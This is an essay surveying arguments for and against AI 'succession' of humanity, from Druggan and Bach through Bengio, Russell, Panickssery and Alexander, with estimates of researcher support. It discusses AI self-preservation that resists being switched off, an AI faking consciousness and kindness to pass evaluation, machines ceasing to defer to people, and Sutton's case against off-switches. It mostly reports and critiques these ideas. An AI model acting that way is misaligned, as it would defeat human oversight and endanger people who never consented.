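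Several powerful people have associated themselves with e/acc. According to Vox, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Verdon online, "you cannot outaccelerate me." None of this amounts to endorsing succession. Altman was joking about speed, and an investor can like e/acc because it opposes regulation without having any view on whether AI should succeed humanity. Verdon has said that he is indifferent to biology, but whether his admirers agree is mostly guesswork.

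### Michael Druggan and an enormous number

Druggan, an engineer with a degree from Carnegie Mellon, lost his job at Musk's xAI in the summer of 2025. He said on X that the company had let him go over posts about his "stance on AI philosophy", TechIssuesToday reported. He had identified with the idea of a worthy successor. When another user wrote, "I would prefer my child to live," Druggan answered, "Selfish tbh." He later deleted the reply, but TechIssuesToday published a screenshot.

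PUPUWEB's *Could AI’s Wild Ethics Debate at xAI Impact Your Job Security?* quotes another post in which he explains his reasoning. He supposed that a future AI could have "10^100 times the moral significance of a human" and concluded that stopping it would be "extremely selfish", even if it threatened him. This view is conditional and more careful than his reply about the child suggests. He did not claim that anyone was building such an AI, but if someone did, he would think it wrong to prevent it, which goes further than accepting it.

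By Druggan's figure, the AI would matter 10^100 times as much as one human being. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so if every atom were a person, the AI would still matter 10^20 times as much as all of them together. Someone who multiplies value by probability would have to sacrifice everyone alive, about 8 × 10^9 people, for a one in 10^80 chance of creating it, because that chance would be worth 10^20 people. Most people would take this as a sign that something is wrong with the multiplication or with the figure.

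In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks whether there could be entities that deserve priority over us as we do over frogs, and sees three possible ways for this to come about. The most straightforward is for them to have far more of something that already counts morally. On a utilitarian view, which grounds moral standing in pleasure and pain, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a person might deserve much greater weight. Robert Nozick imagined a similar creature, the "utility monster", in 1974, but he meant it as an objection to utilitarianism. He thought we should doubt a theory that tells us to sacrifice everyone to it.

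"Selfish" is also the wrong word for a parent who wants their child to live. The parent is putting someone else first, and many parents would die to save their child. Druggan could call this partial or biased instead, but he would then have to argue that people should be impartial even about their own children, which many moral philosophers deny.

### Joscha Bach and the longest game

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, is calmer than Druggan and harder to classify. In The Inside View's *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, he said, "Per default, our species is going to expire." He was talking about the way people live now, not predicting that AI would wipe us out. He compared humanity to swarming locusts because it has grown very quickly from a few hundred million to several billion and shows no sign of knowing how to stop. He said that species that rise fast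 tend to fall hard, but declined to give a probability or date for humanity's end.

Bach thinks AI might help people predict the consequences of what they do. In his view, they can no longer do this themselves because the world changes faster than they can model it. He hopes everyone will one day be able to ask an AI how a purchase or a business decision would affect the whole species. He saw no reason to fear AGI and thought a good outcome likely. He also found consolation in how lucky we are. Very few creatures have ever lived in comfort, with plenty to eat and nothing hunting them, and he thinks the few generations that have should be grateful and not grieve that it may end.

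Bach described his standard for an artificial mind on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Joscha Bach*). "Ideally," he said, one would build agents that "play the longest possible games". By a game he means a way of holding off entropy, the tendency of things to run down. Cancer plays a shorter game than a healthy organism because it grows at the expense of the body it lives in and usually dies with it. On this view, an AI that wanted to last would take care not to wreck the larger system it belonged to.

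Bach mentioned an exception that damages the argument, an infectious cancer that Tasmanian devils spread by biting one another. The tumour outlives each animal it kills. (It has killed most of the devils, not all of them as Bach's wording suggests.) A parasite that can move to a new host depends much less on keeping the current one alive. An AI that depended on human power stations would have to keep people alive, but one that could build its own, or leave for the asteroid belt as Schmidhuber expects, could play a very long game without us. Length alone is a poor measure of worth anyway, since bacteria have survived for more than three billion years. Bach seems to recognise this, because he adds that the agents should be "doing interesting stuff".

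The title of The Trajectory's *Joscha Bach* episode repeats the idea of building an AGI to play the longest games. Faggella describes the podcast's guests as discussing which minds "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". Bach's own remarks show that he accepts the eventual end of the species and welcomes AGI, but he does not quite say that AGI should take humanity's place.

### Ben Goertzel's two-stage handover

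Ben Goertzel, the computer scientist who did most to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", has spent his career trying to build it. He once worked with de Garis and shares his term "Cosmist" for people who want godlike machines, but he rejects his friend's forecast of a war. Goertzel's *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010) opens with a set of convictions that he credits mostly to the writer Giulio Prisco. They include the predictions that people will merge with technology and that many will grow into new kinds of mind, while "some of us will continue to be humans". Goertzel welcomes this form of succession, which combines merger with coexistence, and works to bring it about.

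In a 2012 paper, Goertzel considered whether humanity should first build an "AI Nanny", an AI somewhat cleverer than people, with access to surveillance systems and control of many robots. It would stop anyone from developing dangerous technology, help to end disease and scarcity, and refuse to do anything that a large majority of people opposed. Its makers would design it to strongly resist changing its own goals or rapidly increasing its intelligence. Within 200 years, it would have to give up control to a more intelligent AI. Goertzel offered this as an option to discuss and was not sure it was wise.

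The plan is unusual in including a timetable and something close to a popular veto. It would also allow the time that Faggella wants. But humanity would lose control at the first stage, when the Nanny took charge of the robots, and everything afterwards would depend on its makers having designed it correctly. If they could build an AI that reliably respected the wishes of the majority for two centuries, they would already have solved most of the alignment problem. Goertzel has since shown less interest in delay, and he opposed the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

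### Whether anyone could apply a test in time

Sutton would find it misguided to examine candidates this way. He told David A. Price, in a passage that Slashdot reproduces, that AIs are like children, and asked whether parents would want a switch to turn off a child who misbehaved. Parents do not make a baby prove itself before letting it grow up. Sutton's own condition, that change should be voluntary, does not specify what kind of AI takes over, while Faggella's condition on the AI does not require people to agree. Someone who wanted to protect both people and the future would presumably insist on both conditions.

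The comparison with children works only because we know so much about children. Billions of them have grown up, nearly all with the same basic feelings as their parents, and no single child has ever been able to overpower everyone else. Even so, societies keep police and prisons for adults who commit crimes. A new kind of mind has no such record, so it is reasonable to ask for some evidence before trusting it with everything, though that evidence is hard to get.

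Faggella's guests disagree about consciousness. The philosopher Susan Schneider's episode of The Trajectory is subtitled "Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not", and a later guest said that "digital mind" is a contradiction in terms. If that guest is right, no computer could ever meet a requirement that successors be conscious. Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a test in which examiners ask an AI about ideas that come easily to conscious beings, such as surviving the death of one's body or swapping bodies with someone else. The test works only if the AI hasn't learned how people talk about these ideas. Today's language models have been trained on thousands of such discussions, so their answers wouldn't show whether they are conscious. The machine that Sutton hopes to build, which would start with no specific knowledge of the world, would be much better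 suited to the test, provided that its makers kept it away from human conversation until afterward.

Expanding powers are easier to observe, but only in an AI that is acquiring them. A short trial would show growth over a few weeks, but Faggella wants growth that continues for ages. A longer trial would give better evidence, but the AI would be more powerful by the end of it. Bach's standard is even harder to test, because nobody knows how long a game will last until it is over. Druggan's standard would require a unit of moral significance, which does not exist.

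A clever AI could also pretend to meet the conditions. If it wanted power and knew what its evaluators were looking for, it would have a strong reason to act conscious, curious and kind until they approved it.

The best available answer is to hand over gradually. People could let an AI run a port or a small power grid, watch it for several years, and take the job back if they disliked the results. They would learn a lot about its competence and habits, but much less about how it would behave once nobody could remove it, because somebody could throughout the trial. Succession requires an irreversible transfer of power, and the first one would be an experiment without precedent.

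Even a perfect test would not help if some developer skipped it, because a single company could decide the matter for everyone by releasing an unworthy superintelligence. All developers would have to wait until a candidate passed, and somebody would need the power to make them wait. Faggella therefore needs much the same slowdown across rival companies and countries as people who want no successor at all. Their demands would differ only once a candidate passed.

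## The case for keeping humanity in charge

Some people want humanity to stay in charge because they think handing over control is dangerous, and proof that an AI was safe would satisfy them. Others think people would be entitled to refuse even a wise and kind successor, so they could still oppose an AI that passed every test Faggella or anyone else devised. AI researchers have mostly focused on the danger, while philosophers and essayists have done more to defend the right to refuse.

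### Bengio on the harm a few people could do

Yoshua Bengio, Hinton's fellow Turing Award winner, knew the arguments about AI risk for years without taking them seriously. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared, when he realised his children and grandchild might not have a life in ten or twenty years. He attributes the change to "love, not fear". Garrison Lovely, a journalist who interviewed him, compares him to the Manhattan Project physicists who later opposed the hydrogen bomb.

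Bengio's main reply to people who would accept replacement is that even a few of them could endanger everyone else. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, from 2024, he says the simplest reason an AI might want to preserve itself is that somebody gave it that goal. He suspects that a small minority would do so because they "value intelligence over humanity". An AI that wanted to survive would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, and could do so by controlling or getting rid of them. He made a similar point to CNBC, according to Futurism's *Intelligence gives power. So who’s going to control that power?*, calling the people who might be happy to see machines replace humanity a "fringe" who "can have a lot of power".

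His 2023 *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* includes a formula that shows why a fringe is enough. He asks readers to estimate the probability of four things:

- A: within ten years, we will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford;
- B: if so, someone will tell such an AI to do something catastrophic;
- C: if so, someone will make such an AI autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself;
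- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us anyway.

The risk of catastrophe is then roughly

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Suppose A and D are each 50 per cent, C is 40 per cent, and B is zero because nobody wants a catastrophe. The risk is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that the risk can be high even if nobody means any harm. One successionist who set an AI free with good intentions would be enough for C to happen.

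Bengio also gives a reason to doubt Sutton's hope that people and AIs will cooperate as trading partners do. He argues that deals between people or countries hold only when neither side can be confident of defeating the other, and a superintelligence might well be confident of defeating us.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio wrote with colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and that could also act as a check on AIs that do pursue goals. In January 2026 he told Fortune that his latest research pointed to a technical solution and that his optimism had risen "by a big margin". If he is right, people could have the cures and discoveries they hope for from superintelligence without creating a successor. But he had admitted in the FAQ that it would not be hard to write a program that used such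 a system to pursue goals of its own, so somebody would still have to prevent that.

### Russell's machines that don't know what we want

Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the leading AI textbook, briefly mentions AI replacing humans in his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?* He says some people think the planet would be better off with intelligent AI systems than with humans, and responds, "I disagree, we could take a vote on that."

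Russell spends more time on what to build. He sees no way for people to keep power forever over machines more powerful than themselves, so he looks for a different kind of problem to give machines, one that people will be glad to have solved however well the machines solve it. A fixed goal won't do because it may leave out something people care about, as King Midas did when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Russell would have machines act in people's interests while remaining uncertain what those interests are, which he calls an assistance game.

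Suppose a household robot is considering throwing out a box of old papers. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that its owner would be glad, a gain of 10 points for her, and a 40 per cent chance that she would be upset, a loss of 10. Throwing out the box is worth 2 points on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10), and leaving it alone is worth nothing. If the robot asks first, it throws out the box only if she would be glad, so asking is worth 6 points on average (0.6 × 10). For the same reason, a robot that might be about to make a mistake should let her switch it off. Russell and his colleagues published the mathematics of this in 2017.

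However, the value of asking depends on how reliably the owner answers. If she gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, asking is worth only 6 − 10*e*, which falls below 2 once *e* passes 0.4. More generally, if the robot is right about her with probability *p*, it gains by asking only if *e* is less than 1 − *p*, meaning that she makes fewer mistakes about her interests than it does. A robot that was 99 per cent sure would have a reason to ask only if she was wrong less than 1 per cent of the time.

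A machine of this kind defers to people because deferring gets them what they want, and it might stop deferring once it knew better than they did. Russell says that much work remains on understanding human irrationality and on stopping machines from satisfying people's preferences by manipulating them. One way to keep the machine deferring is to have it count the value people place on deciding for themselves. If a robot's owner would be annoyed to find that it had decided without her, even correctly, the robot should take that into account. Russell's scheme can therefore keep people in charge, but only to the extent that they care about being in charge and the machine knows it.

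Sutton thinks it is arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones. Russell can reply that the machines he proposes would have no goals of their own for people to override. Today's language models may acquire such goals, which he considers a fundamental mistake. Engineers train them to imitate people, and a system that imitates people well may come to pursue human goals on its own behalf. Some chatbots have tried to persuade users to marry them, a goal Russell calls normal for a human and "deviant" for a machine.

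### Lanier's refusal to see a successor

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to invent virtual reality, denies that AI is a being to which humanity could hand over control. In a 2023 New Yorker essay, "There Is No A.I.", he argued that people should think of AI as a tool, not a creature. He sees a language model as a collaboration between the millions of people whose writing it combines, and he wants companies to track whose work contributed most to an answer and pay those people. In an earlier book, *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), he warned that when a machine seems intelligent, people may have lowered their standards to make it seem so.

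Lanier also gave an example of what he thinks successionism does to its believers. He told Vox's Sean Illing about a lunch in Palo Alto where young AI scientists said they would never have a "bio baby", because parents become devoted to their child when they ought to be devoted to the AI of the future. The anecdote is second-hand and concerns only a few people. But if they were serious, they had decided to give up ordinary love for a child because they saw that it conflicts with their ideal.

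Lanier's account of AI fits a chatbot trained on human text better than it fits the agent Sutton is trying to build, which would learn from its own experience. Calling something a tool also wouldn't make it safe. But Lanier is right that describing AI as a new creature can distract people from the companies that own the machines.

### Partiality

Bengio, Russell and Lanier leave open what people should do if a safe and admirable successor appeared. Nina Panickssery addresses that case in *Why I am not a successionist*. She concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required "biological meat-humans". She objects to succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her relatives to strangers and wouldn't kill or sterilise her family to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

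Her concession is sensible. A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession*, an essay critical of successionism, pointed out that anyone who says what makes humans valuable has allowed for the possibility that something else would be better. If the answer is intelligence or the capacity for joy, an AI might have more of it. Parents don't have this problem, because they don't love their children for coming top in a ranking. Set out in steps, the argument is:

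1. People may favour those who are close to them, even over strangers who are better or happier.
2. Belonging to the same species is one way of being close.
3. Replacement would sacrifice human beings for the sake of others who are not close to us in this way.
4. People may therefore refuse to be replaced, even by something better.

Few people would deny that we may favour our families, but the claim that eight billion strangers are also close to us in a way that matters morally is much more controversial. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended something like this in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, three years after his death. He observed that people treat "it's a human being" as a reason all the time. Someone who rescues a drowning stranger, for example, doesn't first consider how rational the stranger is. Williams also thought it was a mistake to feel small because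 we don't matter to the universe, since we can still matter to one another. He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who understood us very well and concluded that the world would be better without us, and he wrote that the only question left then would be which side you were on.

Panickssery says that her preference is "hardwired" by biology. One reader replied that he also had a hardwired urge to hurt people who opposed him, and worked hard to suppress it. He is right that biology alone doesn't justify an urge. People also have to endorse it on reflection, but most people do endorse loving their families, and very few endorse cruelty. The same reader thought we might one day love our successors as we love our grandchildren, though he would want to meet them first. If we did come to love them, some people might willingly make room for them. But expecting to love them is not a reason to give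 up the people we love now, just as parents who know they would love a second child don't agree to give up the first in exchange.

Panickssery accepts very gradual change to humanity if each generation grows out of the last and endorses the next. Chimps evolving into humans would be fine on this view. She contrasts this with a hypothetical in which chimps raise llamas for meat, until the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet.

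The argument shows that people are allowed to refuse replacement, but not that they have a duty to. It is also a weak objection to coexistence under AI rule, because someone can put their family first without insisting that the family run the town.

### The speciesism charge

Page reportedly called Musk a speciesist for this kind of preference. The psychologist Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in 1970 to criticise the way people treat animals, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous a few years later. The argument behind the term is that species, like race, does not in itself affect how much someone's interests matter. If so, favouring humans because they are human is the same mistake as favouring white people because they are white.

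The comparison is uncomfortable for defenders of partiality because racists have also defended their views by appealing to loyalty to their own kind and describing a race as an extended family. Singer, replying to Williams in 2009, pointed out that people have often asked "which side are you on?" during wars and ethnic conflicts to shame anyone who doubted the cause.

Williams had anticipated the comparison and argued that racists and sexists have rarely thought it enough to say that someone was black or a woman. They usually added false claims about intelligence or character, which suggests they knew they needed a further reason, whereas "it's a human being" needs none. This reply is not very convincing. Some racists have felt no need for a further reason, and people may find "it's a human being" sufficient only because they have never had to justify it to anyone who wasn't human.

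A better reply distinguishes favouring some people from wronging others. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's education, but he may not steal another child's school fees to pay for it. Slavery and segregation went beyond favouritism, since they deprived living people of freedom and rights. Refusing to create a successor deprives nobody of anything, because the successor doesn't exist. But this reply covers only the decision not to build one. If conscious AIs already existed, forcing them to work for us because they weren't human would look much more like racism, and Moravec's plan to keep superior robots in bondage would be hard to defend.

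Scott Alexander, the blogger who favours trusting an aligned AI, turns the comparison with racism against the people who make it. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he imagines that scientists detect a fleet of advanced aliens coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He bets that even Page would side with the humans. He then asks whether a Native American who didn't want English colonists to wipe out his people would have been a racist. Alexander argues that the stronger party, however advanced, has to respect others' rights to life, liberty and property. This is a strong argument against a violent takeover, but it doesn't apply to a peaceful one that respects those rights.

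Singer's own principle also gives successionists less than they might expect. He holds that similar interests deserve equal weight, whatever the species of those who have them. A woman's interest in staying alive doesn't shrink because something cleverer has come along. The idea was meant to protect animals from a more powerful species, so it is odd to use it to clear the way for one. (Someone could still argue, as Druggan did, that a successor might matter more than everyone alive, but rejecting that sum would not make a person a speciesist.)

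A related complaint is that giving AIs human values would be a kind of forced assimilation. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of reasons people give for not worrying about AI, attributes it to advocates of AI rights, who use Moravec's phrase "mind children". Forced assimilation is cruel to people because it takes away a language and way of life they already have. An untrained system has no values to lose, and its makers will influence its values whatever they do.

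Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, defended what he called "human chauvinism", accepting the insult, in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* summarises his argument as the claim that humans built civilisation and their history justifies their continued control of it. On this view, AIs may join the conversation, but it remains a human one. The Salient's critic agreed that humans should stay in charge but thought Ball had failed to show why, because he said so little about virtue or about what makes human life good. History is a weak basis for the claim, since families that found companies are often bad at running them. But if people deserve to be in charge because of their virtues, a more virtuous machine would deserve it more, which is the conclusion Panickssery's appeal to partiality was meant to avoid.

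### Consent

Even someone with no particular attachment to humanity might ask who gets to decide. The argument from consent is as follows:

1. AI succession would permanently change the lives and prospects of everyone alive.
2. Nobody may do that to people without their agreement, or at least the agreement of institutions that answer to them.
3. Most people have not agreed to it, and no such institution has agreed on their behalf.
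4. A few researchers or companies therefore have no right to bring it about, however good the result might be.

Bengio comes close to this position. He wrote in 2023 that a "big, diverse group of people" should take part in deciding which AI systems to develop. A year later he asked whether company bosses or democratically chosen governments should decide which advanced AI systems are too dangerous to release, and thought the answer obvious to anyone who believes in democracy. He would give control of the most powerful systems to international organisations that serve no single company or country. The physicist Anthony Aguirre writes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that, when polled, overwhelming majorities want slower and more careful development and don't want AI that could eventually replace their species.

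If the public doesn't understand the subject, as successionists may reply, that would be a reason to explain it to them. Surgeons know far more about surgery than their patients do, and they still have to get consent before they operate.

Supporters of AI succession might also point out that nobody asked the world's permission for the printing press or the steam engine. The objection has some force, because if every large change needed everyone's consent, none would ever happen. But the people whom factories harmed could still form unions, vote, and pass laws about working hours. If humanity lost control to AIs, people would have no comparable way to correct the mistake. The same point answers the objection that patients waiting for a cure haven't consented to a delay. Bengio admits that caution might mean finding a cure for cancer a bit later. That delay would be a serious harm, and people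 would die because of it, but society could still reverse its decision to wait.

It is harder to say how much agreement would be enough. In the discussion of Panickssery's essay, one reader guessed that no long-term outcome would appeal to more than half of humanity. She answered that most people surely don't want AI to replace humanity in the foreseeable future. Both could be right, since people can agree to reject one outcome without agreeing on which they want. A third reader proposed splitting the universe between "Mundane Mandy", who wants her friends and family to flourish in their biological bodies, and "Galaxy-brain Gavin", an impartial transhumanist. Mandy would get everything within a billion light years, and Gavin would get the rest. Another reader replied that Mandy doesn't want to risk everything she cares about on the small chance that Gavin gets his utopia. If the attempt went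 wrong, she would lose her share too.

Sutton concedes much of this argument when he says that change should be voluntary and objects to making everyone follow a single vision. Hendrycks and colleagues, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), quote him describing the creation of superintelligence as an achievement "beyond humanity, beyond life, beyond good and bad". But a laboratory that built and released a superintelligence would impose its own vision on everyone else, including the billions who object.

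People have every right to object to succession even if, as Sutton could argue, it comes about through countless separate choices and nobody imposes it. They have the same right to ask factories to stop causing pollution that no single factory intended. If Sutton means what he says about voluntary change, he should want people to be able to refuse it, and he should consider it wrong to build an uncontrollable AI over their objections. Even if he is right that some developer is bound to do it, that doesn't give any particular developer permission.

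The consent argument would hardly apply if most of humanity voted freely to hand control to AIs, with guarantees for those who voted against.

### Self-determination

Teslo's essay of November 2026 suggests why people might still be making a mistake. She leaves aside anyone who welcomes human extinction and addresses people who think it would be fine for a benevolent AI to look after humanity. She asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and how people would remain useful to one another. She warns that even the futures its supporters describe as good may preserve much less of what people love about being human than they imagine. Her worry can be put like this:

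1. It is good for people to direct their own future by making decisions that count, apart from whatever else those decisions get them.
2. Under a ruling AI, people's decisions would count only as far as it allowed.
3. People would therefore lose something even if it ruled kindly and they were better off in every other way.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill raised the same worry in 1861. He imagined a good despot of superhuman energy who managed all the affairs of a passive people. He thought their minds would shrink, because people have little reason to think hard about questions they will never get to decide. More recently, the philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. Bengio calls our ability to control our future "our liberty" and says it needs defending like any other human right.

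The best reply is Alexander's 2026 essay *Against Against Handover*. He distinguishes "true successionism", in which AIs kill people or override their interests, from "handoverism", in which people put aligned AIs in control because it serves human interests. He thinks true successionism is very bad and finds handoverism plausible. In his view, people who insist on human rulers think like ethnic nationalists, who want a leader from their own group so that they can feel dominant. He sees government as a service, and argues that we should let robots make laws if they do it better than people, just as we should let them collect the rubbish. He imagines an election in which one candidate is a perfectly aligned AI, cleverer, kinder and more honest than its human rivals and closer to the voter's own opinions. He says that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama were obviously not looking for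 the candidate who most resembled them.

The comparison works for the election but not for everything Alexander defends. Voters who chose Obama could have removed him four years later. If voters could also remove an AI president, they would still govern themselves, and it wouldn't matter much that the president was an AI. Alexander also proposes giving every citizen an AI representative that votes as they would if they were better informed, and whose decisions they could override. That might give people more say than they have now. But according to Teslo, the arrangement Alexander seems to like most is a godlike AI that arranges the world as it sees fit. People would have no way to vote it out and would have only its kindness to protect them.

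Alexander has a stronger argument about armies. Would-be dictators need soldiers and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Once AIs do both jobs, whoever commands them could seize power permanently. Alexander thinks the safest solution is to build military AIs that are loyal to democracy itself and would refuse an order to overthrow it, though he admits this is a kind of handover. If the alternative to rule by a kind AI is permanent rule by a few people with robot armies, most of humanity loses its self-determination either way and may prefer the AI. Someone who wants to keep "humanity" in charge therefore has to explain how to keep a few people from taking power.

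Ball faces the same difficulty. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay based on his Harvard lecture and published by OpenAI as his personal view, describes a company whose AIs do the research, negotiate the contracts and allocate the capital. Ball argues that if human managers only slow the company down, competition will push them to give up control, and that the same could happen throughout the economy without anyone voting for it. But according to the Salient, his remedies include restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. The critic complained that this would leave the government and a few companies with a monopoly. Humans would still be in charge, but most people would have no more say than under a machine.

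### Samuel and Alexander on how far humans may change

The argument for keeping humanity in charge also depends on what counts as humanity. Sigal Samuel, the Vox reporter who attended Faggella's New York symposium, rejects succession but thinks its usual opponents answer it poorly. They tend to pick out certain fixed human traits and say that people may use technology to cure diseases but not to improve the species. Her example is Pope Leo, whose encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* calls on people to "remain profoundly human".

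Samuel objects that there has never been a fixed human nature to preserve. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, and algorithms are changing what we pay attention to. She accepts that people may look very different in a thousand or a million years, and wants a humanism that helps them decide which changes to welcome or refuse. She quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls the older view the "naive version of humanism". In her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor takes up the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have to keep making themselves, because nothing settles in advance what they will be.

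Samuel's version of humanism is more attractive than the naive one, and it answers the successionists' complaint that their opponents want to freeze the species, but it is harder to apply. Someone who gets a brain implant to treat deafness is plainly still one of us, but a series of small and welcome changes could eventually produce something nobody today would recognise. Samuel holds that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us", which suggests asking whether a change is good for the people who undergo it. Replacement fails that test because nobody who undergoes it is left to benefit, while most enhancements would need to be judged one at a time. She also warns about who will do the judging. Several of the rich technologists she associates with successionism want to escape democratic governments by founding colonies in space or private cities on Earth. That is a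 reason not to leave the decision to them, though it doesn't show that their view of AI is wrong.

Alexander's position in 2024 was between Samuel's and Faggella's. He could imagine a future in which AIs and cyborgs settled the galaxy, remembered humanity fondly, and made art that we couldn't understand, and he would be basically fine with that. He could also imagine an unconscious machine that killed everyone and turned the galaxy into paperclips. He expected something in between by default, and thought it would take a great deal of work to create AIs he would be comfortable leaving the future to. He argued that this work would also make AIs trustworthy enough to help decide what should happen to humanity, so people should do it first and settle succession later. He would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace us by force. Panickssery would presumably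 refuse even that AI, which would have to accept her refusal if it respected the rights Alexander cares about.

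## How many AI researchers share the view

Nobody knows how many AI researchers would accept or welcome AI succession, and the large surveys of researchers have not covered the question. People who have looked into it mostly describe a minority, usually a small one, but they base this on their own conversations.

### Estimates from conversation

Critch, who introduced the word "successionism", gave the best-known figure in a post on X. He recalled that more than 5 per cent of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction risk argued that human extinction caused by AI would be morally all right, and that about another 5 per cent argued it would be a good thing.

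Critch was relying on memory and did not say how many people he had talked to. If it was 200, then 5 per cent is ten people, and sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 9 per cent. A bigger problem is that researchers who discuss extinction with someone known for worrying about it are probably not typical of the field. A person who says extinction would be good is also easier to remember than one who says it would be terrible. Some may have been arguing for fun, while others who held the view may have kept quiet because they expected it to appal him. Critch's figure is decent evidence that the view extends beyond a few famous names, but it is poor evidence of how many researchers share it.

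Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that the number of believers is "small" but that they are "positioned in stations of great influence". Landymore, reporting this, also attributes to Lanier the claim that many AI researchers complain about people's attachment to their own species. Both could be true, since a researcher can complain about that attachment without wanting humans gone, but Lanier's quoted words are the better guide. He gave no names or numbers. Price calls the view a "niche position" but also gives no count, at least in the published excerpts.

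Jasmine Sun, the journalist whom Qureshi interviewed in June 2026, has a wider basis for comparison because she talks to researchers from the leading laboratories, off the record and for an hour at a time, about their general views on AI. She has heard what she calls "successionist-lite" views from influential people in the field. One man at a conference workshop complained that everyone was worrying about what would happen to humans, when he was more worried that "the monkeys" would still be in charge. Another told her on a walk that he cared more about what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than about what would happen to people next year. Sun finds these views troubling, but she doesn't think they are the majority view in the laboratories, or even common.

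The first man plainly prefers AI rule. The second may just find people a dull subject, which is a strange thing to hear from someone building AI but does not amount to approving of their replacement. Neither would let Sun use his name, which suggests that the list of public endorsers is too short. (Vox's report that laboratory staff attended one of Faggella's symposia adds little to the count, since attending is not agreeing.)

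### What surveys have asked

The largest surveys of AI researchers have measured how likely they think a catastrophe is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Half of those who answered put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5 per cent or more.

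That 5 per cent is a probability, whereas Critch's is a share of people. Researchers' estimates of the risk don't measure whether they would welcome the outcome. Two researchers could both put the risk at 10 per cent, with one deeply worried and the other thinking it would be no great loss. A third could put it at 1 per cent and wish it were higher. Hinton gives extinction a substantial chance and dreads it, whereas Schmidhuber welcomes succession and expects people to survive.

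The same survey also included a question closer to researchers' attitudes. It asked how good or bad the long-run effect of human-level machines would be for humanity, with five options from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", and gave human extinction as its example of the worst. This wording assumes that extinction would be extremely bad, which successionists dispute. A researcher who thought extinction would be bad for humanity but very good for the universe would have to choose "extremely bad", so the answers don't distinguish that researcher from one who was horrified by the prospect.

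In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark asked readers what future they wanted, including whether humans should still exist, be replaced, or become cyborgs or uploads, and invited them to answer online. But anyone could take part, and people who read a book about superintelligence and then fill in a questionnaire about it are an unusual group. No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of AI researchers about this.

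Polls of the public also come close to measuring support for AI succession, but don't measure it directly. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, polled 2,000 American adults. Sixty-four per cent thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development with little regulation. People in the majority could still disagree about whether a safe AI should take over gently. But since so few want even fast, lightly regulated development, it seems unlikely that many want to be replaced.

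In a useful survey, researchers would anonymously rate how good or bad several outcomes would be, such as AI rule with people living comfortably, a slow decline in births, and extinction by force. Until someone runs one, any estimate from 1 to 10 per cent of researchers is defensible. The uncertainty matters less than it would in an election, because believers don't need a majority to have an effect. If the leading laboratories had 5,000 researchers between them, 1 per cent would be fifty people.

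### What podcast guests argue

Researchers also reveal their views in long public conversations. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to map arguments about AI risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where many of the field's leading figures have been interviewed. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and a version revised in September 2026 covers the first 493 episodes.

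Two language models separately break down each guest's remarks into chains of reasoning, each with a conclusion and the premises that support it. A third model compares the two results and produces a final version. The models sort the premises into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and evaluations, and label each conclusion optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. Then they pair every optimistic chain on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker and look for the disagreements from which the others follow.

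On existential risk, causal claims account for about 40 per cent of the root conflicts and forecasts for 26 per cent. Evaluations account for 11 per cent, although they make up nearly 17 per cent of the premises. In one pair, Yann LeCun thinks people can keep AI under control and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks they can't, but both treat extinction as unacceptable. If many guests had welcomed human extinction, we would expect more conflict over values, so this is some evidence that few of them did.

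Truong and colleagues also count arguments about succession. On the pessimistic side, they list seven chains of argument from six speakers who conclude that AI will make humans obsolete and become the "successor species", and two chains from two speakers who expect machines to outlast biological humans over cosmic time. These speakers predict succession but don't necessarily endorse it, so they shouldn't be counted as successionists on this basis.

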